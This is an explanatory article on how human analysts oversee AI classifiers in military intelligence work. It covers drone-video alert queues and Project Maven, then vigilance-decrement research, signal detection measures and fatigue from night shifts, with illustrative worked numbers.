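# Human Oversight of AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis: Fatigue, Staffing and Error

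## How analysts and classifiers share the work

In human oversight of AI-assisted intelligence analysis, software examines material that an intelligence service has collected, such as drone video, satellite imagery or intercepted communications, while a human analyst remains responsible for what the service reports. The software is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each item to a category, such as "vehicle" or "no vehicle", and in most cases gives it a score. An item that the classifier flags for the analyst is called an alert. Services have also begun to use language models, the software behind chatbots, to summarise and draft text. The analyst is responsible for catching the errors of both kinds of software, sometimes at night or near the end of a long shift, and sometimes with more items waiting than anyone could examine. Few researchers have tested serving analysts under these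 conditions, and much of the evidence comes from other occupations.

### Work on a watch

The work is easiest to see in full-motion video, the continuous footage that drones and other aircraft send to the ground. The US military calls this work processing, exploitation and dissemination, which means making the footage viewable, examining it, and sending out what it shows. When the federal government activates it, the 102nd Intelligence Wing does this around the clock and in near real time at a ground station in Massachusetts, for U-2 spy planes and for Global Hawk and Reaper drones. The contractor FGS advertises for a video screener to work shifts, support missions at any hour, and liaise between the flying units, the exploitation crew and the mission's customers. A US Army listing on the jobs site Jobg8 describes a more senior post, whose holder directs the crew and authorises the release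 of its products. These advertisements don't describe how a shift actually goes, but they show that the work involves more than watching a screen.

When NIMA, then the US imagery agency, brought in experts from nearly 20 imagery organisations to describe video work, they identified two separate processes. In the real-time process, analysts view known targets, search for new ones and extract information that meets preset criteria, all immediately or within seconds. The second process, follow-on exploitation, comes later.

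Writing an assessment is slower still. The author gathers reports from several sources, weighs them, and states a judgement and how confident they are in it. Coordination between agencies, checks on sourcing and final approval then take hours or days, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. A colleague may find a mistake in a written draft, but a lorry that a watch analyst overlooks is off the screen in seconds, and the mistake goes unnoticed unless somebody replays the footage. The two kinds of work also compete for the same people. *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis*, by Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021) for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that routine tasks often keep intelligence analysts from larger strategic studies.

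The Air Force was short of analysts before it had software to help them review footage. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It*, General Larry James, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, cited a RAND forecast that by 2016 the service would need more than 100,000 analysts to process everything it collected. In *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013) recommended software that would steer analysts towards the significant frames. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, cameras consistently outnumbered trained analysts, and in some cases nobody reviewed the drone footage, according to the CSIS explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

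Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work founded Project Maven in April 2017 as the Pentagon's response to a flood of drone video. That same month, Breaking Defense (2017) described analysts as overwhelmed by the footage. *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), Trajectory Magazine's report on a speech by Maven's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, describes adding 1,000 analysts as unrealistic. Work's memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the new team the narrow first task of providing software to detect objects in drone video, classify them and raise alerts, in support of the campaign against Islamic State. The memo lists reducing the "human factors burden" among its purposes but sets no target for accuracy.

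### From sensor to report

The first chance to miss a missile launcher driving along a road comes before any software runs. The drone's camera may be pointing elsewhere, or cloud and trees may cover the road, and no later step can recover what the camera didn't capture.

The classifier then scores the segment, but it can recognise only the kinds of object engineers have trained it on. Colonel Drew Cukor, chief of the Maven team, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* that the project would start with 38 classes. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, NIMA's successor, warns that models trained on a fixed set of images risk quickly becoming obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment and practise deception. The classifier may therefore give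 a low score to a launcher with new camouflage and a high score to a fuel tanker shaped roughly like a launcher.

A score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold. Segments above it become alerts; segments below it go to storage, or nowhere. A lower threshold lets through more launchers and more fuel tankers together, and a higher one removes both. Only a better classifier, or a better picture, separates the two more cleanly. (Psychologists make the same distinction for human observers, between sensitivity, how well a person tells targets from everything else, and criterion, how much evidence the person requires before reporting one.)

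The alert then joins a queue, where it waits if the analyst is busy with earlier ones. An alert opened ten minutes late is almost no use to a customer who needs an answer within seconds. Once the analyst opens it, there are four possible results. Confirming a real launcher is a hit, and dismissing it is a miss. Confirming the fuel tanker as a launcher is a false alarm, and dismissing it is correct.

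An analyst can correctly identify an object as a tank and still report the wrong model. Pierson notes that knowing whether an object is a tank or a truck is often enough for analysis, but targeting may depend on telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. In Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of the project, detections appear inside yellow boxes on the video and analysts validate the labels. CSIS describes how a user can then select a detected target, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach, and order the strike, all in one interface. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, says the same job used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. Those transfers were slow, but they gave several people a chance to notice that the launcher was a fuel tanker, though they may not have used it.

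### Ten thousand segments

Some arithmetic shows how much these errors matter. Suppose that a day's video comes to 10,000 segments and that 20 of them contain a target. The classifier flags 90% of the segments with a target and 2% of the rest. (These are illustrative figures, not measurements of any system in service.)

| | Target | No target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | about 200 | about 218 |
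| Not flagged | 2 | about 9,780 | about 9,782 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only about one alert in twelve is real, even though the classifier is right about 98% of empty segments, because the base rate is low. The base rate is the share of all items that contain what the analyst is looking for. Here it is 0.2%, or 499 empty segments for every one with a target, so the 2% of empty segments that are wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90% of targets that are caught. If 200 of the 10,000 segments held a target, the same classifier would produce 180 true alerts and 196 false ones. If only 2 did, it would produce about 200 false alerts and at most 2 true ones. Accuracy measured on a test set full of targets is therefore a poor guide to how many of an analyst's alerts will be real when targets are rare.

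Now suppose that the analyst confirms 85% of the 18 true alerts. Together, the analyst and classifier then find about 15 of the 20 targets. A target is found only if the classifier flags it and the analyst confirms it, so the combined detection rate is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is lower than either rate alone. Of the roughly five missed targets, the classifier misses two and the analyst about three.

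The three targets the analyst missed are recoverable, at least in principle. Better sleep, a shorter queue or a second reader might raise the analyst's detection rate from 85% to 95%, which would increase the total found from 15 to 17. A faultless analyst would find 18. The last two targets are among the 9,782 segments that nobody opens. A person who reviews only alerts can remove the classifier's false alarms but cannot correct its misses.

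The unit's records show how many alerts turned out to be false, so it can work out how often to believe an alert. The records do not include targets that the classifier missed, so the unit would not notice them. To estimate how many were missed, someone has to examine unflagged footage or insert footage whose content is already known.

If the analyst wrongly confirms just 5% of the 200 false alerts, ten false reports go out with the 15 true ones, and two in five reports are wrong.

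Lowering the classifier's threshold is the obvious way to recover the two lost targets, but the longer queue could cancel the gain. If the change raises the classifier's hit rate to 95% and its false alerts from 2% to 6%, one more target reaches the queue along with about 400 more false alerts, and the queue grows from 218 items to 618. An analyst who still confirms 85% of the targets in the queue would now confirm 16. But if the analyst's rate drops to 80% because the queue is nearly three times as long, the total falls back to 15. Whether longer queues have this effect on analysts, and how large it is, would have to be tested empirically.

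Real footage differs from the example in a few ways. The segments are not independent, so a launcher that the classifier misses in one may trigger an alert in the next, although whatever hid it the first time, such as tree cover, may well hide it again. How the software displays its results matters more. If it draws boxes on a live feed, an analyst who is watching can still spot a launcher with no box around it, but an analyst who sees only a queue of alerts cannot. However, someone still has to watch the live feed, and the purpose of the software was to reduce watching. Many analysts also do not work from alerts at all. Pierson credits Maven with moving its analysts from exhaustive scanning to supervision, but she also complains that US agencies still do most of their imagery exploitation by hand. She wants faster adoption and sees this as a failure, but it means that in much of the system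 people still see footage that no classifier has flagged.

### Who starts, who answers, who can stop it

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes another way to divide the work besides the alert queue. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine can start, take over or hand back part of a task. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, was trying to settle a dispute between colleagues who wanted software agents that act for the user and those who wanted better tools for users to work themselves. He thought a good system needed both. Several of his twelve principles carry over easily to a watch: the software should consider what the user is attending to before it interrupts, the user should be able to call it up or dismiss it directly, and it should offer less precision when it is less certain. An alert queue with no way back to the raw footage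 is only half a mixed-initiative system, because the classifier can bring segments to the analyst but the analyst cannot look for others.

Horvitz also gives a rule for when the machine should act, and it doubles as a rule for setting an alert threshold. His test system, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Acting on that estimate has two possible outcomes, depending on whether the user really wanted help, and so does holding back. Let B be the benefit of acting, compared with doing nothing, when the user does want help, and C the cost of acting when the user does not. Acting and waiting have equal expected value at the probability

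p* = C / (B + C)

and the software should act only above it. Put an alert in place of the calendar. If overlooking a target is 50 times as bad as sending the analyst a needless alert, then p* is 1/51, or about 2%, and the classifier should flag anything with at least a 2% chance of being real. Seen this way, a queue in which eleven alerts out of twelve are false may be just what the costs call for.

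The rule is hard to use for two reasons. First, it needs true probabilities, and a classifier's score may not be one. Horvitz trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling and half not. If engineers train a target classifier on a similar half-and-half set and don't correct its scores for the rarity of targets, it may give a segment a score of 90% when the real probability is much lower. If only 20 segments in 10,000 hold a target, the real probability is about 1.8%, just under the threshold. Second, the threshold changes with the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. During a busy hour on watch, an analyst is both deep in a task and in a hurry.

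Horvitz's LookOut prototype could act, do nothing or ask the user. It used two thresholds, waiting below the lower one, asking the user between the two and acting above the upper one. When it could not determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. A video classifier could likewise label an object "vehicle" when it cannot distinguish a launcher from a lorry. This is a design argument supported by a working prototype. Horvitz collected timing data from several email users but reports no error rates, so we cannot tell from the paper whether analysts who work this way miss less.

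Engineers more often describe the division of labour by levels of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does and how much say the person keeps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered the standard version as a basis for choosing which functions to automate, and to what extent. They separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may be highly automatic in gathering material and wholly manual in acting on it. The level can also change during a shift. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* explains that the authority to switch automation on or off can lie with the person, lie with the computer, or be shared through suggestions and approvals. Here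 the idea of levels of automation overlaps with mixed initiative.

The scheme is better for describing systems than for predicting what people will do with them. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this sort may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what observers see. A level on the scale is therefore a poor basis for estimating an analyst's error rate.

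For oversight, what matters most is what happens if the analyst does nothing, and machines fall into three groups on that basis. A machine that filters chooses which items the analyst sees, and the rest stay unread unless the analyst looks for them. The Cipher Brief describes National Security Agency software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can sort through millions of intercepted communications and read only the relevant ones. A machine that recommends gives the analyst an answer and takes no further step until the analyst decides. Maven Smart System does this when it ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike a target, and according to CSIS a person still has to give the order. (In 2017 Cukor had said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".) A machine that acts unless stopped sends its answer onward by itself, and the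 analyst can only veto it. Public accounts of intelligence work contain no clear example of this third kind, although The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement". It does not explain what that involvement is.

One system can filter at one step and recommend at the next, so the same lapse by an analyst has quite different results at different steps. In the earlier example of a queue of 218 alerts, an analyst who runs out of time might leave 40 unopened, of which three on average are real. The service misses those three targets if the machine only recommends, because none of the 40 alerts goes out. If the machine acts unless stopped, all 40 go out as reports, and about 37 of them are false.

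## How detection declines during a watch

The analyst in the earlier example confirmed 85% of real targets from the first alert to the last, but people who watch for rare events usually find fewer targets as time passes. This decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, can begin within minutes, even in people who are rested and motivated.

### Mackworth's clock

British aircrews searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more radar blips the longer a flight went on, although they were well trained and motivated. Noyes notes that radar operators worked eight-hour shifts at the time. In 1943 the Royal Air Force turned to the psychologist Norman Mackworth. Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that Mackworth set out to find the best shift length for operators.

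Mackworth reproduced the monotony of the job with a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface, one step every second. Participants had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 steps. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a 30-minute break between them.

Detection fell sharply after the first half-hour. The US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts this early loss at about 10% and reports a slower decline over the rest of the two-hour watch. Participants who took a break returned to full performance.

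Two other groups watched for two hours while also attending to something else. One group waited for instructions by telephone and, after an hour, received a single message urging them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered their detection overall, but detection rose sharply after the message. The other group had a second display, on which an aircraft was supposed to enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference to their detection.

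Later experiments mostly produced the same curve, steep at first and then flatter. A 1974 review by Teichner, cited in the National Research Council chapter, found that the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15. The size of the decline varies more than its shape. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that each showed observers about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it started at around 70% and ended just above 50%, after 80 minutes in one case and two hours in the other.

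Some tasks do not follow this pattern. When Jerison asked observers to monitor three displays at once, detection declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues found little or no decline when people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. But those observers missed many signals throughout, so a steady detection rate does not prove that a watch is going well.

### Sensitivity and criterion

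A fall in hits can come from lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion or both, and the hit rate alone cannot distinguish them. With the false-alarm rate as well, signal detection theory gives a separate measure of each. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to report. (The formulas assume that the evidence for targets and for non-targets follows two normal curves of equal width.)

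Suppose an analyst starts a watch confirming 85% of real targets and 10% of harmless items, and an hour later confirms 70% of real targets. The table shows two ways the watch could end, using the earlier queue of 18 real and 200 false alerts.

| | Start of watch | Later, false alarms also fall | Later, false alarms unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 70% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 4% | 10% |
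| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.32 | 2.28 | 1.81 |
| Criterion, c | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Real alerts confirmed, of 18 | about 15 | about 13 | about 13 |
| False alerts confirmed, of 200 | 20 | 8 | 20 |

In the middle column sensitivity barely moves. The analyst can still tell a launcher from a fuel tanker almost as well as before but lets more doubtful cases go. In the right-hand column the analyst really has become worse at telling them apart. (The criterion rises there too, although the analyst demands no more evidence than before. It is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint moves when the curves draw together.)

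An analyst who has grown too cautious can start catching the missed targets again by reporting doubtful items with low confidence, or after a reminder of how often targets occur and how serious a miss is. Neither remedy will restore lost sensitivity, because reporting more items, like lowering a classifier's threshold, adds false alarms along with hits. An analyst who has lost sensitivity (the right-hand column) needs a rest, a slower stream of items or a clearer picture.

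Growing stricter can also be the right thing to do. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a short review of vigilance research, gives the formula for the best criterion, using the older measure β. This is how many times likelier the evidence must be with a target present than with none before the observer should report it:

best β = [P(N) / P(S)] × [(V(CR) + C(FA)) / (V(H) + C(M))]

P(N) and P(S) are the probabilities of no target and of a target. V(CR) and V(H) are the values of a correct dismissal and a hit, and C(FA) and C(M) are the harms of a false alarm and a miss. In the example, the analyst's own β, which equals e raised to the power c × d′, rises from about 1.3 at the start to about 4 in the middle column, meaning the analyst has become stricter about reporting a target. If the two kinds of error matter equally, the best β is 200/18, or about 11, and the analyst has moved closer to it.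 If overlooking a target is 50 times as bad as a false report, the best β is about 0.22, and the analyst has moved further from it. A supervisor who sees only that hits are down cannot tell whether the analyst's β has moved toward or away from the best value.

### Which of the two falls

Researchers have disagreed about this since 1963, when two teams first applied the theory to watchkeeping. Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter but sensitivity did not fall, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity did fall. Mackworth and Taylor used a different task, in which a clock hand moved continuously and occasionally paused. When J. Mackworth later compared that clock with the original stepping one, sensitivity fell only on the continuous version.

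In 1979 Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. He distinguished simultaneous tasks, in which everything the observer needs is on the display, from successive tasks, in which the observer compares each item with a standard held in memory. In one experiment, people listened to sounds for 45 minutes. The simultaneous target was a tone inside a burst of noise, and the successive target was a tone slightly louder than the others. Hits and false alarms both declined at every combination of task and speed, which suggests that listeners adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target. Sensitivity declined only when the task was successive and the sounds came at 30 a minute rather than 15. Comparing video with a remembered image of a launcher is close to a successive task, while comparing two satellite images side by side is closer to a simultaneous one.

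See and colleagues' 1995 meta-analysis made the loss of sensitivity look much more common. They pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies of adults published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity from the first to the last period by a measure of the scatter in the data. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. These numbers can't be converted directly into a percentage of missed targets. The meta-analysis included only studies that reported sensitivity, so its average does not describe the fall in hits that a supervisor would observe.

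Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity is an artefact. Many modern tasks are so easy that observers make almost no false alarms. If someone starts at one false alarm per 1,000 items and becomes more cautious, a session of a few hundred items may well contain no false alarms at the start or the end. Only the fall in hits is then visible, so the calculated d′ falls even if sensitivity has not changed. To test this, they had people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group's stream also contained lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to targets and lures alone, the criterion still shifted but sensitivity did not fall.

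Fraulini and colleagues replied that this argument has theoretical and methodological problems, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson's team ignored large parts of the literature. Newer methods have narrowed the dispute somewhat. McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signal, fitted a curve to the responses, and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, which are moments when the observer is not attending at all. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies with the same approach confirmed only the change of criterion and the lapses. However, the conference abstract *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* reports that sensitivity fell and the criterion became stricter among 56 people who watched a fast stream of images for any that stayed on screen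 slightly longer. A stricter criterion is the best-supported part of the decline. Sensitivity probably does fall in fast tasks that rely on memory, but this accounts for less of the fall in hits than the meta-analysis suggests.

### Symbols and meaning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from sensory tasks, in which the target is a brighter flash, a longer line or a louder tone. Much intelligence work, however, depends on what an item means, such as when an analyst reads a transcript or checks a vehicle's movements against a report. Experiments on judgements of meaning usually use digits or letters, and their results conflict.

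In 1984, Warm and his colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when the target was any pair that differed by no more than one, but rose under a harder rule that also required the digits to add up to between 4 and 14. Loeb and colleagues failed to reproduce the rise. See and colleagues found that in successive tasks, faster presentation greatly increased the predicted loss of sensitivity for sensory targets and slightly reduced it for symbolic ones. In simultaneous tasks, faster presentation increased the predicted loss for symbolic targets instead.

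In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley suspected that some of these experiments did not really test how people judge meaning. In several, the digits or letters were blurred or crowded, so observers may have had trouble seeing them. In others, the right answer was unambiguous, so errors were more likely to be slips than failures of judgement. They therefore designed a task in which the numbers were easy to read but the right answer was uncertain. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit readings of activity on a computer network and judged whether the set came from normal traffic, which averaged 490, or malicious traffic, which averaged 510. One display in five showed malicious traffic.

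Performance hardly changed over 12 minutes among the 180 online participants analysed. The hit rate fell by about one percentage point and the false-alarm rate by slightly less. In the team's model, lapses rose from about 5% of trials to 7%, and participants became less likely to guess "malicious" during a lapse, but they also became better at estimating the average, which partly cancelled the loss. The same laboratory had found a robust decline in detection in sensory tasks with the same share of targets, which is reasonable evidence that judging clear symbols is less vulnerable over a short spell. These results provide very little evidence about the third hour of reading intercepts, where real targets would also be far rarer than the one in five in these tasks.

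### Why it happens

There are three main kinds of competing explanation for the decline. According to the depletion account, watching is hard work that draws on a limited mental capacity, and constant decisions use it up faster than it recovers. According to the underload account, watching is so monotonous that arousal falls and the mind wanders, which is also called passive fatigue. According to the expectation account, observers start out expecting too many targets, then learn how rare they are and require more evidence before reporting one.

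The case for depletion rests partly on how people feel afterwards. In several studies, observers gave vigilance tasks high scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental workload, with mental demand and frustration contributing most. Frankenhaeuser and colleagues found elevated stress hormones in people during a supposedly understimulating three-hour watch. In 2003 Grier, Warm and Dember compared two forms of a task. In one, meant to make responding mindless, participants pressed a button for every ordinary event and held back for a target. Detection declined in both forms, and workload and stress were equally high.

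These ratings suggest that watching isn't restful, but they don't show that effort causes the decline, because someone struggling to concentrate on a dull screen would also report hard work. Better evidence for effort is that observers generally detect fewer targets when events come faster, even when researchers keep the share of targets the same. If boredom were the only cause, more events per minute should improve detection.

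Depletion does not easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone message, because a brief call seems unlikely to refill a store of mental energy the way a half-hour break might. Gawron lists other findings that favour underload: stimulants, loud sounds and the threat of an electric shock all reduce the decline. Resource control, a variant that Gyles and colleagues describe, explains the telephone result more easily. It holds that capacity stays constant but the observer gradually loses control over it, so more and more of it goes to unrelated thoughts until an interruption restores control.

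Expectation, unlike the other two explanations, accounts for why detection declines more in new operators than in experienced ones, although new operators seem more motivated and alert. Training usually includes many targets so that people learn to recognise them, which leaves new operators with further to adjust on a real watch. Training with fewer targets reduces the decline. Craig examined 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for the idea that observers start by reporting more targets than there are and gradually bring their reports into line with the true number. Gawron also describes a "vicious circle", in which a cautious observer misses weak targets, concludes that targets are even rarer, and becomes more cautious still.

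Depletion predicts a loss of sensitivity and expectation predicts a stricter criterion, but lapses in attention make the two hard to distinguish. An observer whose attention is elsewhere reports nothing, so hits and false alarms fall together, which looks much like caution. Newer studies therefore estimate lapses separately. Their results favour expectation and wandering attention over depletion in short, moderately paced tasks, but depletion remains a plausible explanation in demanding tasks because of the effect of speed. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, also needed more than one explanation. Across two experiments, 123 people detected targets while doing a driving-based tracking task for about 12 minutes, and the pattern of decline differed between the two tasks and with the pace of the targets.

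### From the laboratory to the watch

Rann and Almor doubt that experiments with a single task apply to jobs in which people coordinate several tasks over long periods. Analysts on a real watch talk to the crew, write reports, stretch and look away. If half an hour's rest restores their performance, as it did for Mackworth's participants, the laboratory curve may describe each unbroken stretch at the screen rather than the whole shift. Fisk and Schneider found no decline in people who had practised a detection task until it became automatic, and experienced analysts may recognise common vehicles automatically.

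However, the research began with a failure at work among aircrews hunting real submarines. Johnson and McMenemy imitated field conditions more closely by having US soldiers stand for three hours in a simulated foxhole, watching a realistic scene for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. The soldiers became slower to detect the silhouettes, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Switching tasks may not protect people. Warm and colleagues had people work three consecutive 12-hour days in which four one-hour vigils alternated with data entry, and participants reported becoming more drowsy, strained and fatigued over each day and over the week. Lost sleep makes the decline steeper. It seems safe to expect some decline on real watches, but not to assume that its size or timing will match a clock experiment.

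Cyber defence is the closest parallel to reviewing alerts, because defenders also check items that software has flagged, most of them harmless. Research on their vigilance is sparse. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, knew of only one earlier study, in which McIntire and colleagues found that performance on a simulated cyber task declined over time, along with changes in blinking and pupil size. Sawyer's team recruited 24 volunteers from the staff of Wright-Patterson Air Force Base and the local population to watch lists of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes, looking for a new entry that matched one already on the screen. The display updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and an attack appeared in 5% or 20% of updates.

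Average detection held at about 80% for three ten-minute periods, then dropped to 69% in the fourth. Display speed made a larger difference than time. Volunteers found 89% of attacks on the slow display and 66% on the fast one. Sawyer and colleagues suggest 30-minute shifts based on these results, but a small experiment is weak support for that recommendation. Each combination of speed and attack rate had six people, and those with the slow display and rare attacks had only about four attacks to find in each ten-minute period. Detection did not decline at all in the group with the fast display and frequent attacks. False alarms were below 1%, so the team did not analyse them, and the results cannot show whether the volunteers lost sensitivity or became more cautious.

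None of these experiments tested serving image analysts, so applying their results to a drone crew is extrapolation. An adversary might still use the findings. Sawyer and colleagues describe a "prevalence denial attack", in which an enemy floods a network with harmless traffic built to trigger the software's alerts. Human reviewers would easily dismiss each decoy, but real attacks would become a smaller share of what they see. On the fast display, volunteers found only 56% of attacks when attacks were rare, compared with 77% when they were common.

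## Long shifts, night work and lost sleep

Most of the watchkeeping experiments lasted an hour or two and used people who had presumably slept the night before. A working analyst may face the same kind of screen at five in the morning, ten hours into a shift and 22 hours after getting up. Night work and lost sleep can then cause errors in addition to those caused by any decline in performance during the watch.

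### Four clocks

Four time-related factors contribute to an analyst's fatigue. Time on task is the minutes of unbroken work at the screen, and a break resets it to zero. Hours on shift include breaks and changes of task. Hours awake start when the analyst gets up, which may be long before work begins, and only sleep resets them. Time of day matters because the body has its own daily rhythm, which adjusts slowly when somebody moves from day shifts to night shifts.

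Hours worked, time of day and time since sleep are easy to confuse because a fixed roster ties them together. If every night shift starts at 19:00, the tenth hour always runs from 04:00 to 05:00. A supervisor who finds that mistakes cluster in the tenth hour can't tell which of the three is the cause. To find out, someone has to compare analysts who start at different times, or who slept for different amounts of time before the same shift.

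Long shifts and long periods of continuous watching need different remedies. French, Carretta and Flach (2011), in *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, point out that drone crews typically hand over after eight hours, but that detection begins to suffer long before then. They had 16 civilian and military staff watch simulated video from two street cameras for 45 minutes and look for 11 kinds of suspicious behaviour, one of which appeared about every two and a half minutes. Detection fell in the second 15 minutes and partly recovered in the third. Cutting a shift from twelve hours to eight would not prevent a drop that comes within half an hour.

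A short break does not replace a night's sleep either. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) distinguishes the disengagement caused by undemanding monitoring, the strain of sustained effort, and the effects of lost sleep. Chong and Baldwin write mainly about drivers who supervise automated cars, but suggest that the same mechanisms may apply to radar operators and air traffic controllers. Motivation can delay some kinds of fatigue. In one experiment they describe, drivers reported tiring later when a game rewarded them for driving well. But they regard mental and physical deficits as inevitable if someone stays awake long enough.

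### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Sleep pressure is the need for sleep that builds up with every hour awake and clears during sleep. Nobody is certain what it consists of. Chong and Baldwin describe one hypothesis, that connections between brain cells strengthen during waking activity and that slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, brings them back into balance.

Alertness also depends on an internal clock with a cycle of about 24 hours. The clock raises alertness during the day and early evening and lowers it at night, usually to its lowest point in the hours before dawn. This is why someone who stays up all night often feels worst at around 5 a.m. and somewhat better by mid-morning, despite having been awake for longer.

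On a normal day, the effects of sleep pressure and the circadian rhythm largely cancel out. Sleep pressure is low in the morning, when the rhythm is still climbing, and the rhythm is near its peak in the late afternoon, when pressure has built up. On a night shift, pressure keeps rising while the rhythm falls. The night worker then goes to bed as the rhythm is climbing again, tends to sleep less, and starts the next shift with some of the pressure left over.

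A biomathematical fatigue model describes these two processes with equations. A planner enters when a person sleeps and wakes, and the model predicts their performance for each hour. The US military uses one called SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness). Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's transport aircraft, plans its crews' sleep with a tool based on it. A roster shows when people work but not when they sleep, so the planner has to guess their sleep times unless somebody has recorded them, for instance with wrist-worn activity monitors.

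### One roster, worked through

The following model has the same basic structure as those in use, but the numbers are round ones chosen for illustration:

P(t) = R(t) + 10 cos[2π(t − 17) / 24]

P is predicted performance at clock time t, where 100 is roughly what a rested person manages during the day. R is a reserve that is 100 after a full night's sleep. It loses one point for every hour awake and gains two for every hour asleep, so eight hours of sleep make up for 16 hours awake. The cosine term represents the daily rhythm, which adds ten points at 17:00 and subtracts ten at 05:00.

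Suppose an analyst works two 12-hour night shifts, from 19:00 to 07:00. On the first day the analyst gets up at 07:00 fully rested and doesn't nap. Between the shifts the analyst sleeps from 09:00 to 14:00.

| Clock time | Hours on shift | Hours awake, first night | Prediction, first night | Hours awake, second night | Prediction, second night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | 0 | 12 | 97 | 5 | 88 |
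| 23:00 | 4 | 16 | 84 | 9 | 75 |
| 03:00 | 8 | 20 | 71 | 13 | 62 |
| 05:00 | 10 | 22 | 68 | 15 | 59 |
| 07:00 | 12 | 24 | 67 | 17 | 58 |

Ten hours into the first shift, the analyst's predicted score is 68, compared with 99 at the same point in the shift for a colleague who got up rested at 06:00 and started a day shift at 07:00. At 05:00 on the second night, the analyst has been awake for seven hours less than at 05:00 on the first, but the predicted score is nine points lower. The analyst lost 26 points by staying awake from 07:00 one day to 09:00 the next, and five hours of sleep restored only ten of them.

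A planner can use the model to compare changes to the roster. A nap from 15:00 to 17:00 before the first shift would raise the 05:00 prediction from 68 to 74. Shortening that shift to eight hours by starting at 23:00 instead of 19:00 would leave the prediction at 68 if the analyst still got up at 07:00, because the formula does not include hours on shift. The shorter shift would raise the prediction only if it led to more sleep. Sleeping seven hours between shifts instead of five would raise the 05:00 prediction for the second night from 59 to 65.

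The example is cruder than the models planners use. It would keep subtracting nine points for every further night. In SAFTE, sleep restores more when the sleep debt is larger, so the decline slows. SAFTE also treats sleep as less restorative when the body clock favours waking, and subtracts an amount for grogginess just after waking.

### Why 68 is not a hit rate

The model gives no basis for scaling an analyst's hit rate in proportion to its predictions. If the analyst confirms 85% of real targets when the prediction is 97, it doesn't follow that the rate would be about 60% when the prediction is 68. The model has no term for how hard the targets are to see, how many alerts are waiting or how serious a miss would be. It also doesn't predict whether a tired analyst will dismiss more real targets or confirm more false ones. Its predictions are for an average person, and people differ a good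 deal in how badly they cope without sleep.

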